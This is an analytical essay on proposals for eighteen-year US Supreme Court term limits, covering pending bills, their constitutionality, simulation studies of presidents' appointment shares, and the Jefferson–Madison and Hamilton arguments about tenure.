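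Even if seats opened on a schedule, the Senate could refuse to fill them. When Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland, and the Republican majority never held a hearing or a vote. Donald Trump filled the seat the following year. A timetable with two vacancies in every presidential term would give a hostile Senate regular opportunities to block nominees in this way. Reformers hope that senators would come to regard each president as entitled to two justices, but the schedule itself would not require senators to confirm them.

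Khanna's 2020 bill would have seated a nominee automatically if the Senate did nothing for 120 days, though the Senate could still have voted the nominee down. The Constitution requires the Senate's "Advice and Consent", and a court might not accept silence as consent. Calabresi once proposed confining the president and the Senate together, with their pay and benefits frozen, until they agreed on someone. Chilton and colleagues prefer to use the backups. If a president had named some with a first-year appointment, one of them would take the seat if the Senate blocked the third-year appointment. That doesn't help a president whose first nominee the Senate blocks, so they also consider taking an appointment away from the next president of the obstructing party. This would remove the reason for obstruction, but it would punish voters who may have had no part in it.

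The effect of a refusal also depends on how a plan ends a justice's active service. If the limit is a number of years, the justice stops on the due date, and the seat is empty until someone fills it or a senior justice stands in. If only the nine newest justices hear appeals, all nine continue until a tenth is appointed. A Senate that liked the longest-serving justice could therefore keep that justice in place by confirming nobody. The nine-newest rule thus acts as a holdover rule and rewards delay in the same way as Spain's.

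### The proposals in Congress

In December 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Peter Welch introduced a constitutional amendment that followed Calabresi and Lindgren's approach. A new eighteen-year term would start every two years, sitting justices could stay as long as they liked, and each new justice would serve out the next open term. The amendment lapsed when that Congress ended a month later.

Two House bills from 2025 differ on what happens to the current justices. The Supreme Court Term Limits and Regular Appointments Act, the successor to Khanna's bill, leaves them in active service for life. The Supreme Court Tenure Establishment and Retirement Modernization Act, or TERM Act, moves them to senior status one at a time, longest-serving first. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the Court in 1991, would be first, according to PFAW's *Help Restore Balance to the Supreme Court!*, a campaign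 page for the bill. If an active justice died, the chief justice would choose a retired one at random to fill in.

The TERM Act schedules appointments for the first and third years after each presidential election, next in 2027. If Congress passed the Act early that year, Trump would presumably choose Justice Thomas's successor, so Democrats have little reason to pass it quickly.

Yemi reports in *Three Supreme Court Justices could be forced out at once under plan* that Representative Johnny Olszewski has proposed a constitutional amendment that would make sitting justices retire if they had served more than eighteen years. Justice Clarence Thomas, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito have all passed that mark. Justice Sonia Sotomayor will pass it in August 2027 and Justice Elena Kagan a year later, so the number could be five by the time the states ratified an amendment. Unless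 their departures were spaced out, one president would fill a majority of the Court at once, which staggered terms are meant to prevent.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's bill, the Supreme Court Biennial Appointments and Term Limits Act, uses the nine-newest rule. The first version dates from 2023, and Whitehouse and his co-sponsors reintroduced the bill in July 2026. According to his office's *Whitehouse, Booker, Blumenthal, Padilla Reintroduce Supreme Court Term Limits Bill* (2026), the president would have to appoint a justice, with the Senate's consent, within the first 120 days of the first and third years of each presidential term. The nine most recently appointed justices would hear appeals. The others would hear only cases under the Court's original jurisdiction, such as lawsuits between states, though they could stand in for an active colleague with a conflict of interest.

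| Proposal | Form | Sitting justices | First change on the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchin–Welch (2024) | Amendment | Keep life tenure | When a sitting justice leaves |
| Term Limits and Regular Appointments Act (2025) | Statute | Stay active for life | First scheduled appointment, which adds a justice |
| TERM Act (2025) | Statute | Become senior one by one, longest-serving first | First scheduled appointment after enactment, 2027 at the earliest |
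| Olszewski (2026) | Amendment | Retire if they have served over 18 years | When it takes effect, with several leaving together |
| Whitehouse (2026) | Statute | Stop hearing appeals as nine newer justices arrive | 2029 if enacted before that presidential term, otherwise 2033 or later |

The two dates for the Whitehouse bill come from a clause that delays its start until the first new presidential term after enactment. If it became law in 2027 or 2028, the first appointment would be due by May 2029, but if it had to wait for a Democratic president to sign it in 2029, the first appointment would come in 2033. Supreme 13, which campaigns for a thirteen-member court, uses the later date in *Supreme Court Term Limits Cannot Substitute for Court Expansion* to argue that term limits are too slow. The delay illustrates Vermeule's trade-off because it makes the bill look fair to Republicans but less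 attractive to the people most eager for reform.

The bill would also be slow to produce eighteen-year terms. If it started in 2033 and nobody left early, the ninth appointment would fall in 2049. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the newest member of the present Court, would hear appeals until then, a total of twenty-seven years.

### Can Congress do this by statute?

Article III of the Constitution provides that federal judges "shall hold their Offices during good Behaviour", which lawyers have long read as life tenure. Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure as a protection for judges against the other branches. Most of the academic plans assume that only an amendment can change it. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so reformers have a strong incentive to seek term limits through ordinary legislation.

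Chacha and colleagues propose creating term limits through senior status. They argue that the good-behaviour clause protects a judge's office, and that a senior justice would still hold that office. The justice would keep the commission and salary and continue to judge, with different duties. Congress has wide power over those duties. The Necessary and Proper Clause lets it pass laws to put the judicial power into effect, and it has used this power to set the Court's size and the timing of its sittings. The Constitution also gives the Court its appellate jurisdiction "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make", and the Whitehouse bill relies on these words. Retired justices can already sit on lower courts. By the memorandum's count, more than sixty constitutional scholars and retired judges agree that Congress could create term limits this way. The Brennan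 Center itself campaigns for term limits and has endorsed the Whitehouse bill.

Retired justices, however, chose to retire. The memorandum replies that Congress's past practice of letting justices choose does not make other systems unconstitutional. That is a fair answer to an argument from custom, but it does not settle whether a justice who can no longer hear appeals, which make up nearly all of the Court's work, still holds the same office.

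Turley (2026), in *I Wouldn't Be Unhappy*, a post on his legal blog, calls the Whitehouse bill's treatment of sitting justices a bait-and-switch, because it would effectively put them in a different office from the one the Senate confirmed them to. He also warns that if Congress could decide which justices vote, it could target the most senior or most junior members as it pleased. Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official in Trump's first administration, put the objection more bluntly on X. He described the senior-justice plans as "just converting life tenure into fixed terms and hoping nobody notices", as quoted in Raw Story's *Liberal justice triggers once-indicted Trump ally with massive court shift tease* (2026).

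Turley's warning about manipulation is the best argument against the statutory route. The Whitehouse bill would give appeals to the nine newest justices, while Fix the Court's old plan would have given them to the nine most senior. Supporters can answer that a rule based on seniority treats everyone alike, but on a court with more than nine members these two rules could produce different majorities. If Congress can enact either by simple majority, it can switch between them when it dislikes the results. Exempting the sitting justices would answer the complaint about fairness to them, but it would not prevent this switching.

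The Supreme Court would probably decide whether any such statute was constitutional, and under the TERM Act or the Whitehouse bill, the justices deciding the case would include some who stood to lose their votes. Spain's Constitutional Court was in much the same position in December 2022. A constitutional amendment would avoid both problems, but passing one might not be possible.

### After the midterm elections

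The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Mesa (2026), in Newsweek's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, they will have at least 54 of the 100 senators and about 255 of the 435 members of the House. Three days after the election, CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms* reported that they might push forward with their plans for the Court. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu had promised in June that the House would pass a reform in 2027 if his party won, and that Whitehouse was in line to chair the Senate Judiciary Committee. Support has also spread to the party's centre. *Third Way Proposes Supreme Court Overhaul* (Goddard, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the centre-left think tank Third Way published its own plan in October to limit justices' terms.

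On 20 November Justice Sotomayor told an audience at the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia that she "wouldn't be unhappy with term limits", CNN reported. She added that no other democracy appoints judges for life, which may be slightly overstated, since Whitehouse's office counts five countries with life tenure on their highest court. Her remark was news because she had earlier said that nobody could constitutionally take away her job for life. The two statements are compatible, because a justice can favour term limits and still think that they require an amendment or cannot apply to sitting justices.

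None of the proposals is close to becoming law. An amendment would need the votes of 67 senators and 290 members of the House, if all of them voted, and then ratification by 38 states. A statute would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who can veto it, is in office until January 2029. In a Marquette Law School survey from June 2026, cited by Chacha and colleagues, 73 per cent of Republican voters support term limits. But Republican politicians have a friendly majority on the Court and little reason to give it up. An opinion column in the Miami Herald puts the next real opportunity in 2029, if the Democrats then hold the presidency and both houses, and notes that they would presumably have to end the filibuster first.

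## Measuring a predictable share of influence

The argument's second premise is that a known number of appointments is a known share of influence. Influence on a court can mean the number of judges a president appoints, the share of seats those judges hold, or control over how cases are decided. A timetable fixes the number of appointments and therefore the share of seats. Control is harder to predict because it takes five votes out of nine, and whether a president's appointees can get them depends on who else is on the court and how the judges vote.

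### From appointments to seats

If a court has *n* seats and terms of *T* years that end at even intervals, *n*/*T* seats fall vacant each year. A majority that holds office for *g* years therefore fills *gn*/*T* seats, which is a share of *g*/*T* regardless of the court's size.

With eighteen-year terms, a president who serves four years fills 4/18 of the seats, or 22 per cent. One who serves eight years fills 8/18, or 44 per cent. The formula stops working when the time in office, *g*, is greater than the term length, *T*, because the majority is then replacing its own appointees.

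| Years in office | 18-year terms | 12-year terms | 9-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| 8 | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| 12 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

These shares grow gradually and then shrink. A president who appoints justices in 2029 and 2031 has one appointee on the Court until 2031, two from 2031 to 2047, and one again until 2049. Together, the two justices serve 36 Justice-years, where a Justice-year is one year of service by one justice.

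Chilton and colleagues point out that the appointments made in a presidential term yield an average of 36 Justice-years of service under any tenure rule. Nine justices serve 36 Justice-years in every four calendar years, and some president appointed each of them. If presidents fill vacancies promptly, the average is the same whether justices serve for five years or for life. (The actual figure for 1937 to 2020 was 34.) So term limits cannot change the average president's influence, but they can make presidents' shares more equal.

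Under life tenure the shares are very unequal. Sundby and Sherry (2019) report in *Term Limits and Turmoil* that Franklin Roosevelt appointed eight justices who served a total of 150 years. An even share for his twelve years as president would have been about 109 years. Carter appointed no justices. Trump has made no appointments in his second term, because Justices Alito and Thomas have not retired. Stanton (2026) reports in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* that a Democratic Senate will be able to block any nominee from January.

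Luck evens out slowly between the parties. From 1969 to 2021, Republicans held the presidency for 32 of 52 years (62 per cent) and made 15 of the 19 appointments (79 per cent). By 2022, Republican appointees had held a majority on the Court for 53 years, although Democrats had won five of the previous eight presidential elections. Ayres and Kandula (2022) partly attribute this to strategic retirement.

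### Replaying American history

The formula assumes that the timetable is already running and that everybody serves a full term. To see what happens without those assumptions, Chilton and colleagues replayed American history with five plans in force. These were the plans of DiTullio and Schochet, Calabresi and Lindgren, and Cramton and Carrington, along with Khanna's 2020 bill and Fix the Court's plan to make new justices wait for a place. Each simulation works like this:

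1. The plan takes effect in a chosen year between 1937 and 1970.
2. The presidency and the Senate change hands exactly when they really did.
3. The justices who were on the Court that year leave when they really left, unless the plan makes them go sooner.
4. Presidents fill vacancies under the plan's rules, always with someone aged 55.
5. Every year, each new justice has a random chance of dying, based on death rates among federal judges of the same age. If one dies, the plan's rule for early vacancies applies.
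6. The simulation ends after fifty years.

They repeated this for every starting year, so the results do not depend on a single date. They kept the real elections so that they could compare each plan with what happened under life tenure. This assumes that a different Court would not have changed any election, which they acknowledge is doubtful because the justices intervened in the disputed 2000 election in *Bush v. Gore*.

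| Plan | Average length of transition | Average Justice-years for the president at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| DiTullio and Schochet | 10.6 years | 46.9 |
| Khanna bill | 34.6 years | about 33 |
| Fix the Court | 34.6 years | about 23 |
| Cramton and Carrington | 45.4 years | 50.8 |
| Calabresi and Lindgren | 52.4 years | 47.8 |

The transition ends when every active justice is serving an eighteen-year term. DiTullio and Schochet's plan takes at most sixteen years, and the average is lower because some sitting justices die before their turn to leave. The article's discussion gives that average as thirteen years, not 10.6. Calabresi and Lindgren's plan can take up to 69 years.

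The last column shows who gains from the change. Under three of the plans, the president in office at the start gets more than an even share, up to 41 per cent more under Cramton and Carrington's. The Khanna bill gives early presidents slightly less than 36 Justice-years, presumably because some of their justices die and are replaced by retired colleagues rather than new appointees. Fix the Court's plan gives early presidents much less because their justices spend part of their terms waiting.

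The shares are unequal even after the first president. Under Cramton and Carrington's plan, the president gets 72 Justice-years or more, twice an even share, in five per cent of presidential terms. Justices who join before all the old ones have left can serve for longer than eighteen years, and a president who is in office when a justice dies gets an appointment that would have gone to a successor. The Khanna bill and Fix the Court's plan never give a president more than 40 Justice-years.

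Chilton and colleagues' most striking result is that term limits would have made lopsided courts less common. They call a court extremely imbalanced when presidents of one party appointed at least three-quarters of its members, or seven of nine. The Court met that definition in fifty of the eighty-four years from 1937 to 2020 (59.5 per cent). With term limits, the median share of such years ranged from 27.5 per cent under the Khanna bill to 41.2 per cent under Fix the Court's plan.

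Term limits make some justices leave under a president of the other party, so neither party can lock in a seat, according to a 2024 article in the Washington Monthly. Without term limits, a seat can stay with one party. Anthony Kennedy, Ronald Reagan's last Supreme Court nominee, retired under Donald Trump, who replaced him with Kennedy's former law clerk, Brett Kavanaugh.

Bailey and Yoon (2011), in *‘While there’s a breath in my body’*, find that strategic retirement does little to change the political influence on the Court. They simulated sixty years of future elections in which each party had an even chance of winning and every new justice was 55. The simulated justices were liberals or conservatives who could time their departures to suit a friendly president. On average, for every liberal who stayed on because a Republican was president, a conservative retired early for the same reason.

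That is consistent with the result on imbalance, because retirements that cancel out over many possible futures can still prolong one party's majority in the one future that actually happens. Bailey and Yoon also agree that term limits would make the Court respond more to elections, and found that turnover would rise dramatically.

Chilton and colleagues found that one party would have held the presidency, Congress and a majority of the Court less often with term limits, though one might expect a more responsive Court to side with the government of the day more often. One party actually held all three in 32.1 per cent of years, while the medians under the term-limit plans were between 23.5 and 29.4 per cent.

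The Senate is a bigger threat to the timetable. Depending on the plan, between 62 and 75 per cent of the simulated vacancies opened while the president's opponents controlled the Senate. If senators blocked every nomination for these vacancies, as they blocked Merrick Garland's in 2016, most presidents would not get their two appointments, and the formula would give a president's maximum share instead of a forecast.

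All these figures describe who appointed the justices. Chilton and colleagues count every Republican appointee as a conservative and every Democratic appointee as a liberal, and their simulations ignore precedent. They note that Justices John Paul Stevens and David Souter, both Republican appointees, ended their careers as reliable liberals. A court with seven Republican appointees therefore did not always have seven conservative votes.

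### How equal shares produce alternating control

Suppose two parties, A and B, take turns in office for eight years each, and whichever is in power fills one of nine seats every two years. Each party makes four appointments per turn. On the day A takes office, B has appointed five of the nine justices and A has appointed four. Listed from the longest-serving justice to the newest, the appointing parties are B, A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B.

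| Appointment | Who leaves | A's seats | B's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's first | – | 4 | 5 |
| A's first | B's appointee | 5 | 4 |
| A's second | A's appointee | 5 | 4 |
| A's third | A's appointee | 5 | 4 |
| A's fourth | A's appointee | 5 | 4 |
| B's first | A's appointee | 4 | 5 |

The party in office gains a 5–4 majority with its first appointment and keeps it until its rival makes one. Over the long run each party fills half the seats, and neither ever has more than five. But if the justices vote with the party that appointed them, then for eight years A wins every case that divides the parties, and for the next eight B does. A change in one seat, 11 per cent of the court, takes A from losing all these cases to winning them.

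The appointments also differ greatly in effect. A's first appointment changes the majority, while the next three only preserve it by replacing A's own appointees.

The result depends on how often power changes hands. If the parties alternated every twelve years, their long-run shares would still be equal, but A would take office facing a 6–3 majority of the other party's appointees. Its first three appointments would replace its own earlier appointees, and it would not win a majority until its fifth, eight years after its first. The court would therefore mostly oppose the government, whereas in the earlier case it would mostly side with it, even though the timetable and the long-run shares are the same.

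The eight-year version is plausible, although American politics is less regular than this. Between 1953 and 2025 there were ten unbroken periods of one party holding the presidency, and six of them lasted eight years.

In the eight-year example, the majority changes 2.5 times every twenty years. Chilton and colleagues counted how often it would have changed with real elections and found 0.9 changes every twenty years under life tenure and 1.6 under DiTullio and Schochet's plan. The other four plans had medians below 0.9, but their transitions are so long that sitting justices with life tenure remain on the Court for much of each fifty-year simulation. For a timetable that is fully running, 1.6 is probably the better guide.

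### The final period problem

When a court often splits 5–4, each justice's vote is more valuable, including the votes of justices who are about to leave. This worsens the final period problem, because a justice who wants another job could use their last few votes to please whoever might offer it. There is evidence that members of Congress and their staff do something similar before they become lobbyists.

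Anthony Marcum, quoted in R Street Institute's *Term Limits, 11 Justices, Balancing & More*, warns that justices could use the Court to launch later careers. Former Justice Stephen Breyer shares this worry but told a Harvard audience that a long fixed term would answer it, according to The New York Sun's *At Harvard, Breyer Muses on End of Life Tenure*.

On a 7–2 court, one justice with an eye on a new employer would seldom change a result. Chilton and colleagues therefore counted how often a departing justice could make the difference. On average, 62 per cent of departures came when the Court was split 5–4 by appointing party, and in 42 per cent the departing justice belonged to the majority of five. (In the alternation example, every departing justice does.)

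Their 2021 Good Authority article, *Biden's commission is examining Supreme Court term limits*, gives a slightly different account, in which over half of new justices would join a court split 4–4. That seems too high, because a departure from a 5–4 court leaves a 4–4 split only if the departing justice was in the majority. The article's own figures imply about 42 per cent.

The 42 per cent measures opportunity, and there is little evidence that justices would take it. Someone appointed at 55 would leave at 73, when many people are ready to retire. Former Supreme Court justices are so rare that law firms and universities would want them however they had voted. Government posts are a more realistic worry because they depend on the goodwill of the party in power. Nearly every American state and many countries limit their top judges' terms or ages, and Chilton and colleagues found little sign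 of harm there. A study of Italy's Constitutional Court found that judges put more effort into cases likely to improve their reputations, but it did not show that fixed terms were the cause.

Appointing older justices would give them even less reason to think about their next job, but it would also make a president's eighteen years of influence less certain. If presidents always appointed people aged 50, a plan that fills gaps by recalling retired justices would need a recalled justice in 6 per cent of years. The figure rises to 42 per cent for appointees aged 60 and 76 per cent for those aged 70.

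### Loyalty and precedent

Control would alternate as regularly as in the example only if justices always voted with the party that appointed them. Sundby and Sherry varied that assumption in a study of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. They imagined that eighteen-year terms were already in force and replaced the longest-serving justice every two years from 1975 to 2019. After each replacement, they examined whether the new Court would keep *Roe*, or restore it if it had already been overturned.

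Each justice has a set probability of voting for *Roe* that depends on the appointing president's party and the make-up of the Senate. In the version with moderately loyal justices, a Democratic appointee has an 85 per cent chance if Democrats hold at least sixty Senate seats, 75 per cent if they have a smaller majority, and 65 or 55 per cent if Republicans control the Senate, depending on the size of their majority. A Republican appointee's chance ranges from 15 per cent with a large Republican majority to 45 per cent with a large Democratic one. Sundby and Sherry simulated 10,000 votes for each Court and took the share that favoured *Roe* as the probability of its survival.

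Other versions raise or lower loyalty by ten percentage points. Deference to precedent makes every justice less likely to vote against whichever ruling is in force.

| Loyalty to the appointing party | Deference to precedent | Predicted reversals, 1973–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | 3 |
| Moderate | None | 3 |
| Low | None | 3 |
| Moderate | 5 points | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 points | 1 |
| Moderate | 15 points | 0 |

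With moderate loyalty and no deference, the Court would probably have overturned *Roe* in 1987, reinstated it in 2009 and overturned it again in 2017. More loyalty makes these changes sharper but not more frequent. In the high-loyalty version, the chance of the Court overturning *Roe* rises from 14 to 62 per cent between 1983 and 1985. In the low-loyalty version, the chance is close to 50 per cent for more than half the Courts.

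Deference to precedent makes far more difference than loyalty does. Five points of deference cut the number of reversals from three to one, although *Roe* would have returned in 2019 if a Democrat had won the 2016 election. Sundby and Sherry also tried giving the Senate more influence and removing the filibuster, which had let a minority of senators block a nominee, but the number of reversals stayed at one.

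At fifteen points of deference, the Court never overturns *Roe*, even though Republican presidents make thirteen of the twenty-three appointments. They would have had their full share of the seats but no control over this question. Sundby and Sherry also see this as a drawback, because a Court so faithful to precedent loses the responsiveness that draws many supporters to term limits.

They think high loyalty and no deference best describe the present Court. Since Elena Kagan joined in 2010, political scientists have ranked every Democratic appointee to the left of every Republican one. But from 1937 to 2010, the justices divided strictly by appointing party in only one of 322 important cases with at least two dissents. An older study, covering presidents from Roosevelt to Bill Clinton, found that presidents' own views explained between 20 and 34 per cent of how their appointees voted in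 civil liberties and economic cases.

The loyalty assumption fits recent years much better than most of the simulated period. In 1992 the real Court had eight Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee, Byron White. It upheld the core of *Roe* five to four in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. White voted to overrule, so all five votes to uphold came from Republican appointees. Under Sundby and Sherry's probabilities, with moderate loyalty and no deference, *Roe* would have had only about a one-in-four chance of surviving that Court.

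The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, even with life tenure. Sundby and Sherry's simulations of term limits also predict one reversal, only earlier, if justices give precedent some weight. The prediction that term limits would cause repeated reversals therefore depends on justices who give precedent almost no weight. Today's justices may fit that description, but then their attitude to precedent makes the law unstable at least as much as the timetable does.

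### Starting from the present Court

Political scientist Jonathan Kastellec's online *MSC Simulator* runs 1,000 possible futures for the Court, starting from the Court as it stood in January 2026. In each one, it simulates presidential and Senate elections, justices' deaths and retirements, and the ideology of new justices. It bases the chances of a change in party control of the presidency or the Senate on the record from 1948 to 2021.

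Users can keep life tenure or choose one of several reforms. Under the eighteen-year option, seats move to the new system one at a time, starting in 2026, until a seat opens every two years. Under a nine-year option, a seat opens every year, so each president makes about four appointments per term. Another setting leaves seats empty whenever different parties hold the presidency and the Senate, which shows how much a timetable depends on senators' cooperation.

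In earlier simulations that assumed life tenure, Kastellec and Charles Cameron found that conservatives would probably control the Court through the 2040s. The chances became even only in the 2050s, according to ABA Journal's *Profs' simulations predict conservatives will control Supreme Court*.

The simulator makes a weaker assumption about loyalty than Chilton and colleagues do. It draws each new justice's score on a left–right scale at random from a range based on past appointments, so two appointees of the same party can differ. It does not model respect for precedent.

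Its starting scores also show why a share of seats is a poor measure of control. The three Democratic appointees score between −0.32 and −0.29, and the six Republican appointees between +0.45 and +0.67. Thomas, at +0.54, is the middle justice, with four justices on either side. If he and then Alito left, and each successor scored −0.30, the middle justice would be Amy Coney Barrett, at +0.45, after the first change and Kagan, at −0.29, after the second. Each change involves one seat, but the second moves the Court's median score about eight times as far as the first.

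These scores need some caution because they are based on newspapers, and few readers of Thomas's opinions would describe him as the Court's middle justice. In the earlier work, Cameron and Kastellec identified Kavanaugh as the middle justice because he had voted with the majority in 97 per cent of the previous term's cases. Two reasonable measures of the same justices can give different answers about who decides close cases, and a timetable for appointments cannot remove that uncertainty.

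### When both sides must agree

Under Germany's two-thirds rule, winning an election does not by itself give the governing parties a majority on the court, because they usually have to choose judges their opponents can accept or trade one seat for another.

Suppose A and B had to follow the same rule in the alternation example. A's first appointment would no longer replace a judge B had chosen alone with one A had chosen alone. If the parties agreed on moderates, neither would have five dependable votes. If they traded seats, some of A's appointments would go to people B had proposed, so the change of government might not change the court's majority. Either way, the court's decisions would depend less on who had won the last election.

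The drawback is that an election winner's share depends on negotiation, so nobody knows it in advance. The timetable still gives the number of vacancies, but that is no longer enough to predict how many judges any one party will choose.

The United States had a weaker version of this arrangement until 2017, when forty-one senators could still block a Supreme Court nominee with a filibuster. Sundby and Sherry found that the filibuster made little difference to *Roe*, but this is limited evidence about the German rule. They assumed that a president whose party had sixty senators could get a nominee only ten points more loyal than a president whose party had a bare majority could. A two-thirds rule that led the parties to agree on moderates could reduce loyalty much further.

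A constitutional amendment could add a two-thirds Senate confirmation rule to an eighteen-year timetable. Thirty-four senators could then block any appointment, and given the Senate's refusal to consider Merrick Garland's nomination in 2016, they probably wouldn't use that power sparingly.

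## Whether each political generation should have an equal share

The third premise, that each majority's share of influence over a constitutional court is worth having, needs its own defence, because the court exists to resist majorities and a predictable share is not necessarily a deserved one. The argument goes back to two letters between Thomas Jefferson and James Madison about whether the dead can bind the living.

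### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson wrote that he thought one generation had no right to bind another, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. If people could burden their land with debts that outlived them, they could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

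To apply this to a whole society, he imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year and the table's death rates would have 348,417 people over the age of 21. Half of them would die within 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, most of the adults alive when the society took on a debt would be dead, and the debt would no longer bind anyone. He set the same limit for constitutions and laws.

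Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal whatever they dislike. He answered that repealing a law is much harder than letting it expire, since the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal.

This carries over well to judges. Under life tenure, a majority that wants to replace a judge has to impeach, which is at least as hard as repealing a law, while a fixed term ends on its own. Sundby and Sherry note that Jefferson proposed limited terms for judges in 1822, after concluding that life tenure was inconsistent with a republic.

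Jefferson's nineteen years are close to the reformers' eighteen only by coincidence. The reformers' figure comes from nine seats and two-year intervals. Adults live longer now, so Jefferson's method would give a longer period today. His principle also does not require equal shares. It limits how long a majority can bind later ones, but nineteen years covers more than four presidential terms, and the principle includes no rule for dividing the judges among them.

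### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), Madison agreed with much of this but doubted that it could work. He considered constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws that make commitments a legislature cannot revoke, such as public debts.

Madison disagreed in principle about debts. He argued that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and whoever enjoys the improvements owes something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people not yet born. Madison thought it enough that the burdens one generation passes on do not exceed the benefits.

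His objections to expiring constitutions and laws were mainly practical. A government under such frequent revision would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and if people could not agree in time, they would have no government. Property rights would lapse along with the laws behind them, so property would lose value as the date approached.

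He also defended tacit consent, the idea that people agree to established laws if they do not openly object. He argued that majority rule depends on it. Nature does not oblige a minority to obey a majority, so majority rule must rest on an agreement that everybody accepted at the start. People born later never expressly accepted it, so if their silence does not count as consent, no majority can bind them until each of them expressly agrees.

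Staggered terms avoid most of Madison's practical objections because the constitution stays in force and only a few judges leave at a time, so everything is never at stake on one date. Staggering replaces judges gradually, as a real population is replaced, rather than all at once like Jefferson's imaginary generation that dies in a day. A milder interregnum is still possible because politicians can leave a seat empty, as Italy's parliament did for fifteen months, but the other judges can usually carry on.

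### The case for equal shares

Modern reformers appeal to fairness between elected majorities. Presidents have appointed unequal numbers of justices, and voters did nothing to cause the differences. Warren Harding appointed four justices between 1921 and 1923, while his successor, Calvin Coolidge, appointed one before leaving office in 1929, according to the Coolidge Foundation's *Supreme Court Term Limits*. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each appointed two in eight years, according to the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits*.

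President Joe Biden set up the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States (2021) to study such complaints. It took no position on term limits but set out the arguments on both sides. It found that presidents made no appointments to the Court in five of the 47 terms from George Washington to Gerald Ford (11 per cent), and in three of the 11 from Carter to Trump's first (27 per cent).

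According to the Commission, supporters of term limits want each judge to be always independent of politics and the court's membership to respond to elections over time. They think a party that wins the presidency more often should choose more of the justices, so they do not think the parties should have equal numbers. They also do not think a president is entitled to particular rulings.

Opponents answer that luck will balance out in the end, but a party's good luck in 2040 does not compensate people whose president had no vacancies in 2028. Justices can also time their retirements, so vacancies are not all luck. Opponents also argue that chance restrains presidents, who cannot count on vacancies. It does limit some presidents, but it gave Harding four seats in just over two years, twice as many as the timetable would give him in a full term.

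The effect of known dates on political conflict is harder to judge. The Brennan Center expects shorter terms to lower the stakes of each nomination, and expects regular vacancies to encourage compromise. Opponents told the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States that two guaranteed vacancies would turn every presidential election into a contest over named candidates for the Court. Each seat could matter less while fights over seats become more frequent.

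Known departure dates also create a new opportunity for manipulation. If everyone knows when a swing justice will leave, lawyers can hurry or delay a case, and the other justices can vote to put off hearing it.

### Hamilton and the people who lose elections

Hamilton (1788) made the classic case for permanent tenure in *The Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. He thought judges were the weakest part of the government because they control neither the army nor the budget and need the executive even to carry out their rulings. The other branches can therefore easily intimidate them, and he argued that permanent tenure would give them the firmness to resist.

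Hamilton denied that constitutional review puts judges above the people. He argued that the constitution expresses the people's will, while a statute expresses only the will of their representatives, so a judge who enforces the constitution is siding with the people. This holds even if most voters support the statute. They can change the constitution by a "solemn and authoritative act", but it binds them until they do. Hamilton expected the worst pressure to come from "ill humours" among the public, which soon pass but can lead to serious oppression of a minority in the meantime.

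Hamilton also wrote that periodic appointments of any kind would be fatal to judges' independence. But his reasons mostly concern judges who need somebody's favour. He expected judges to try to please the president or Congress if either appointed them, and to seek popularity if the people did. A judge who cannot serve again has much less reason to do either, and the change in Strasbourg judges' behaviour after reappointment ended supports this. Hamilton's other worry, that good lawyers would not leave a lucrative practice for a temporary post, has little force when the post is an eighteen-year term on the Supreme Court.

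The rest of his argument is harder to answer. If judges are supposed to enforce the constitution against the current majority, it seems odd to let that majority choose any of them, because a court that follows election results cannot protect the people who lost.

In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl calculated that a new justice had joined the US Supreme Court every 22 months on average. A president could therefore expect about two appointments per term and was almost certain to tip the Court's balance within two terms. About half of the decisions striking down federal laws came more than four years after Congress had passed the law, when the majority behind it might already have gone. Dahl concluded that justices, despite life tenure, could block a weak or passing majority but could not hold out against a determined one for more than a few years.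 He had no opinion polls for most of the period he studied, so he had to treat Congress and the president as representing the national majority.

The eighteen-year plans would create a vacancy every 24 months, roughly restoring the historical pace of one every 22 months that Dahl described. Justices who have left since 1970 served about 26 years on average, according to the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States. With nine seats, that means one vacancy about every 35 months. The present Court is therefore slower to follow elections than the one Dahl described, so his conclusion fits it less well.

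Supporters of long terms can reply to Hamilton that a timetable gives a majority influence over the Court, but only after a delay. With eighteen-year terms, a new president starts with nine justices chosen by earlier presidents and replaces only two in four years. If Hamilton was right that "ill humours" soon pass, many will be over before the Court can change.

### Governments, voters and cohorts

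Jefferson used "generation" to mean a body of adults who die off gradually. An appointment timetable has to use electoral terms instead, because elected officials fill the seats. Somebody who votes from age 18 to 78 can take part in fifteen presidential elections, so mostly the same people usually elect two successive governments, though some change their minds in between.

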